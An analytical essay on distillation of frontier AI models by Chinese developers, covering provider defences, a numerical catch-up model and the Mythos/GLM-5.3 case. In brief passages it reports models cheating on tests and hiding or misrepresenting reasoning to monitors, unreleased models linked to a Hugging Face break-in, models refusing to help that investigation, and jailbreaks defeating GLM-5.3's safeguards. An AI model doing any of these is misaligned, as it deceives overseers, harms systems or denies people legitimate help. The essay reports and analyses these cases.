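A follower usually doesn't need one particular teacher. Suppose a usable example costs $1 from either of two providers, and better controls at the first raise that cost to $5. If the second provider's examples are nearly as good, the follower will buy there. The first provider will see a great improvement in its records, but the follower will lose almost nothing. Zhipu's move from Fable to less protected models, as Anthropic describes it, fits this pattern.

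Nobody appears to have measured how much traffic moves this way. But the incentive is strong, and competition strengthens it, because a provider that adds delays or identity checks, or degrades its answers, may lose honest customers too. Javaheri and colleagues expect users to prefer a better model with weaker defences to a well-defended one that is harder to use.

When AI companies share information, followers find it harder to move from one company's models to another's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. If one company finds that a reseller's accounts share a payment method, the others can look for that method before the traffic reaches them. According to Toner, American AI companies share some of this information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but their lawyers advise them to limit it because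 of the antitrust risk. She asked the Justice Department to clarify that risk. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White House also plans to tell companies what the government knows about foreign campaigns.

AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* describes the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The advisory's recommendations include monitoring usage for signs of distillation, altering responses, and sharing information with cloud companies and aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one service. If a customer uses an aggregator to send 300 similar requests to each of Claude, GPT and Gemini, each developer sees only 300, but the aggregator can see all 900.

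Cooperation of this kind cannot stop a follower from using open-weight models or buying old transcripts. In the experiments, followers also overcame most alterations that left the answers useful, which weakens the case for the recommendation to alter responses. Altering them would make more sense for accounts that a provider already suspects, since honest customers would then seldom receive the altered text. But the agencies say that Chinese companies were already checking answers for signs of tampering.

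### What outside researchers lose

Hidden reasoning makes it harder for independent researchers to study whether a model plans to deceive its users or notices that it is being tested. A summary of the reasoning may omit the evidence they need. TARS would hinder them more than a summary, because it removes the planning, doubt and self-checking that they most want to read. If the deletions are hard to notice, a researcher could conclude that a model never questioned its answer when the provider had removed the passage where it did.

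Altered answers can also distort measurements. In Jiang's test, making 5% of answers wrong reduced the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to about 75.4%. An outside evaluator who didn't know about the defence could mistake this for a decline in the model, or for dishonesty. Safety tests tend to involve thousands of automated requests, often about the model's reasoning, so detection systems may flag the researchers who run them.

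Providers could reduce these drawbacks by giving approved researchers full traces and unaltered answers under an agreement not to train competing models. Anthropic already favours trusted access for sensitive biological work, and argues that providers need information about both the account and the institution to judge whether a user is legitimate. A university laboratory could probably meet that requirement, but an independent researcher might not. The company under study would also decide who gets access.

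## Whether restraint by the leading developers reaches the followers

A leader that holds back a capability for safety reasons can expect followers to keep learning from whatever it still sells, since neither the law nor technical controls have stopped them so far. How much they learn depends on whether the leader stops training stronger models, withholds a finished model, releases it with safeguards, or limits who may use it.

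### What distillation can carry past each kind of restraint

If a leader stops training, it produces no stronger model for followers to copy. They can still distill the models already on sale, which helps them catch up with the leader's last release but does little to take them past it. Their own research continues, though, and they can switch to another leader's models. None of the three leaders appears to have stopped. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

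Followers can't collect answers from a finished model that stays inside the company, but they can read what the company publishes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can train on a published proof, but it is a single example, and outsiders can't ask the model for ten thousand more. Followers also learn from the announcement that the goal is within reach.

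Withholding a model can also amount to only a short delay. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Within weeks, Chinese customers were reportedly trying to extract its abilities.

Releasing a model with safeguards helps followers the most. The filters block answers on dangerous subjects, but customers can still buy answers on everything else, and dangerous skills overlap with ordinary ones. A model that is good at working out why a program crashes already has much of the skill needed to work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash. A follower can distil the ordinary skill, add the dangerous part with its own reinforcement learning, and produce a model without most of the teacher's refusals.

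Leaders also have a commercial reason to make their filters less intrusive. In September Anthropic said its new models would intervene in medical or biology questions 85% less often, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If these reductions came from more lenient filters rather than more accurate ones, they also helped distillers posing as customers.

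Limits on who may use a model work well when the users are few and the company knows them, because a follower needs thousands of answers and a partner that suddenly sent thousands of unrelated requests would be easy to notice. Some answers could still leak through a stolen access key or a partner's stored transcripts. Limits by country work much less well, because proxy resellers hide where a customer is. Registration requirements fall between the two in effectiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

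### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that the best model on sale scores 160 on some scale of capability and a follower's model scores 150. In each development cycle the follower closes half the gap by distillation and adds 1 point through its own research. These numbers are invented, and they serve only to show how the parts interact. If the leader stops at 160 but keeps selling the model, the follower's progress looks like this:

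| Cycle | Gap at the start | Gained from the teacher | Gained alone | Follower's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 156 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 159 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 160.5 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 1 | 161.5 |

The follower passes the leader in the third cycle, and from then on it gains 1 point a cycle instead of 6. The leader's pause has therefore lost it the lead but also slowed the follower.

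A follower in this model never catches a leader that keeps going fast enough. Each cycle the gap grows by the leader's gain, g, and shrinks by the follower's own gain, a, plus the share s that distillation closes. It stops changing when

gap = (g − a) / s

If the leader gains 5 points a cycle, the gap settles at (5 − 1) / 0.5, or 8 points. The follower then also gains 5 points a cycle, 4 of them from the teacher.

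Now suppose that after the third cycle the leader reaches 170 with a new model and withholds it. The follower, at 160.5, has nothing left to learn from the model on sale, so it gains only 1 point a cycle and reaches 170 in the thirteenth cycle. If the leader had sold the new model, the follower would have scored 166.25, 169.1 and 170.6 in the next three cycles, reaching 170 in the sixth cycle, seven cycles earlier.

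The result depends heavily on how much the follower can do alone:

| Share of the gap closed | Own gain per cycle | Cycle in which the follower reaches 160 | Reaches 170 if the leader withholds its new model | Reaches 170 if the leader sells it after cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| A quarter | 1 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Half | 0 | Never | Never | Never |
| Half | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
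| None | 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| None | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A follower that gains 4 points a cycle on its own reaches 170 in the fourth cycle whether or not the leader sells the new model, and removing all distillation delays it by one cycle. A follower that gains nothing on its own never reaches 160. Most real followers presumably fall between these cases, but placing them would require an estimate of distillation's share of Chinese progress, which is missing.

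The model treats capability as a single number, but a follower may close most of the gap in coding and almost none in long research tasks. It also leaves out changes in the follower's own gain. That gain could fall below 1 point if the follower loses access to a teacher that writes tasks or grades answers for its reinforcement learning, and it may rise as the follower's models become good enough to help with research.

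### Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos models is the best real test so far, because the company both withheld and limited access. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

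Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in critical software before attackers do. The news aggregator AllMind lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. OpenAI was finishing a similar model at the time and also planned to give it only to a small set of companies. Followers therefore could not openly buy this ability from either leader in April.

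Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Britain's AISI agreed for narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai judged the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download the model. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) warned that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It reported that simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64%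 and 100% of the time, but that none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards.

The two models do seem close. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real flaws, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance. Z.ai's own result on the benchmark was 54.4%, but NIST describes ExploitBench as tracking milestones on the way to an exploit, so a model can score well without completing many exploits.

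Z.ai matched Mythos Preview, but the leaders' models had improved since April, and Blanco reports that CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

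### Did GLM-5.3 learn from Claude?

Direct distillation from Mythos Preview is unlikely, since Z.ai had no known access to it. Fasano and colleagues write that they had expected the ability to spread because AI was improving so quickly. That could happen without anyone copying their model.

Z.ai's own explanation for GLM-5.3's gains is plausible. It built the model on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it credits the gains to reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Security work suits this method because a program can check whether an exploit runs. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that Z.ai also tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi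 An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

That account doesn't rule out a teacher model, however, since Anthropic says Claude wrote some of Z.ai's training tasks. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to collect security work, Z.ai reportedly turned to Opus 4.6 and another American model. If so, the safeguards on Fable and the limits on Mythos both worked as Anthropic intended, but Z.ai still built a comparable model.

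Opus 4.6 can't have supplied many examples of the new skill. It came out before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Z.ai reportedly used Opus mainly for grading, and a grader can be useful without being able to do the task. The unnamed American model may have been a better source of examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, but nobody has publicly identified it as the model Z.ai used.

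An earlier GLM model shows that a follower can outperform its supposed teacher in this field. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten security scenarios based on unpublished flaws that his team had found, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled. The test is small, and Lebovic assumes the allegation is true, but Z.ai could not have trained on the flaws because they were private.

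On this evidence, Z.ai's own reinforcement learning probably produced most of the improvement between June and August, and closed models probably helped prepare some of the material. No public evidence shows how much later GLM-5.3 would have appeared without the closed models.

### What the restriction on Mythos bought

The restriction delayed open access by about 20 weeks, from Anthropic's announcement in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Fasano and colleagues say the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time. This is a real benefit, but the figure doesn't show how many of them the software's owners had fixed by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3.

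It is harder to tell how much harm followed. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert wrote in early October that there was little public evidence of any change more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models, but accepts that the true answer will take years. Attackers seldom disclose which model they used. The restriction could also partly explain the lack of evidence, if defenders fixed the most useful flaws first.

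Some of Anthropic's caution seems to have reached Z.ai by a different route. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights for two weeks on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay that way (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). But the delay was short and ended in a full release, and Z.ai rejected the reasoning behind the restriction on Mythos. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, not only a few organisations chosen by a closed developer.

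### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were debating internally whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. They worry that reinforcement learning rewards models for cheating on their tests, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

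OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. Its point about internal models has some merit, because Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

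An internal-only policy would end direct distillation of the strongest models, because followers could not buy access to them through resellers or prompt them to reconstruct their reasoning. The public models would become the best available teachers, and what followers could learn from them would depend on how the leader trained those models.

Followers could still gain some ability from a withheld model, because its developer can use it to write training material for the models it sells. Anthropic has no plans to release its Model 2, but staff use it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If some of that data is used to train a public Claude model, a follower that distils the public model gets part of the withheld model's ability.

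In the illustration, suppose the leader uses its withheld model, which scores 170, to train a public model that scores 165. A follower at 160.5 would reach 163.75 after one cycle and about 165.4 after two. If the best public model had stayed at 160, the follower would have reached only 162.5 after two cycles. The leader can control this leakage only by giving its customers a weaker product.

Mills describes a compromise in which the companies sell products for business, science and mathematics but keep their strongest models internal. A product could return a finished program or a candidate drug without letting customers ask the model arbitrary questions. That should make distillation harder, because a follower would get fewer kinds of answers and see fewer of the model's intermediate steps. Distillation would still be possible, since a coding product could produce thousands of solutions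 to customers' problems, and these are useful training examples.

Keeping the models internal would not prevent theft of the weights, and it would make the weights a more attractive target, because followers would have no weaker route to the same ability. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The policy also would not slow the leader's progress, so it is quite different from the halt in training that some employees want. A company that used its best model to speed up its research while followers learned from an older one would probably widen its lead.

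### Does leakage make one-sided restraint futile?

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restraint by the leading developers is futile. He interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had just appeared while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

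The argument predates the dispute over distillation. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that the staged release was useful because others could easily replicate the work, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Domestic rivals can also undo restraint. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)).

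The best reply to the futility argument is that a temporary delay can still be useful. Twenty weeks was enough for the Glasswing partners to find thousands of flaws. But the value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and twenty weeks would be much less useful against a danger that defenders can't prepare for in that time. The futility argument is also weaker evidence about leakage than it seems, because neither GPT-2 nor the Defense Department contract involved distillation, and GLM-5.3 may have depended on it only a little.

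These cases do support coordination between leaders. If Anthropic alone stopped, followers could still learn from GPT and Gemini, but if OpenAI and Google stopped too, followers would run out of better closed teacher models at about the same time. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes Anthropic as writing that, without a global mechanism for coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure.

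### Is leakage a reason to tighten access?

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. In February it said that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If that is right, preventing that extraction would give a leader room to slow down without losing its lead. The illustration supports this for a follower that depends on distillation. A follower that gains 1 point a cycle from its own work takes ten cycles to reach 160 without distillation and three with it.

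Critics point out that closed-model companies stand to gain from rules that burden open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) names David Sacks, the Trump administration adviser, as one of these critics. The companies' interest in such rules is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false.

GLM-5.3 is a stronger objection because this open model matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits within five months, even though Anthropic could hardly have limited access to Mythos Preview much further. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues for moving beyond a debate about keeping frontier models from attackers. Tight safeguards can also hamper defenders. After the break-in at Hugging Face, American models refused to help the company investigate, so it used GLM-5.2.

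A longer lead also doesn't guarantee that the leader will spend it on safety. The leader might use the time to test its models more carefully or to train stronger ones. Restricting access supports restraint only if the leader has separately committed to restraint.

### Do dependent followers slow down with their teacher?

Leakage could help those who want the whole field to slow down. If most of a follower's progress comes from distilling a leader's models, the follower loses its main source of progress when the leader stops. The blog Interconnected, whose author had visited most of China's leading AI developers, even suggests that allowing some distillation may help keep a competitor behind, because a distilled model can't surpass its teacher.

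The best reply is that followers can choose whether to depend on the leaders. They distil because it is cheaper than the alternatives, and when there is nothing new to distil, they can move their money and staff to their own research. The same blog concedes that people still build the models and that hardworking students end up ahead of their teachers. Lebovic's test of GLM-5.1 suggests that this may already have happened in at least one field. A leader that stops should therefore expect followers to slow at first, but be much less confident that they will stay slow.

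### Does a cut-off push followers to build their own data?

Interconnected, like Millidge, expects that losing access to distillation would set Chinese developers back only temporarily. In its account, they distil mainly because they are short of good data. China has no equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told the author that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But the blog considers a data industry easy to start compared with one that makes advanced chip equipment.

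In the illustration, a cut-off could therefore help or hurt the leader. Suppose that losing access pushed a follower to double its own gain to 2 points a cycle. It would reach 160 in the fifth cycle, two cycles later than with distillation, and 170 in the tenth. If it had kept distilling, it would have reached 170 in the sixth cycle if the leader kept selling its best model, but only in the thirteenth if the leader withheld that model. A leader that plans to hold back its strongest models therefore has less to gain from cutting off access to its older ones.

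The blog argues that a cut-off would mostly hurt independent developers, because those inside large technology companies have their own data, and it notes that Anthropic had not caught any of the latter. Anthropic has since accused Xiaomi and Alibaba, and its count for Alibaba is by far its largest. This weakens that part of the blog's argument, since these companies evidently still wanted Claude's answers despite having other data.

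The better reply to the blog is that followers are building their own data sources anyway. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in its own security environments the same summer it sent Claude more than 3 million requests, by Anthropic's count.
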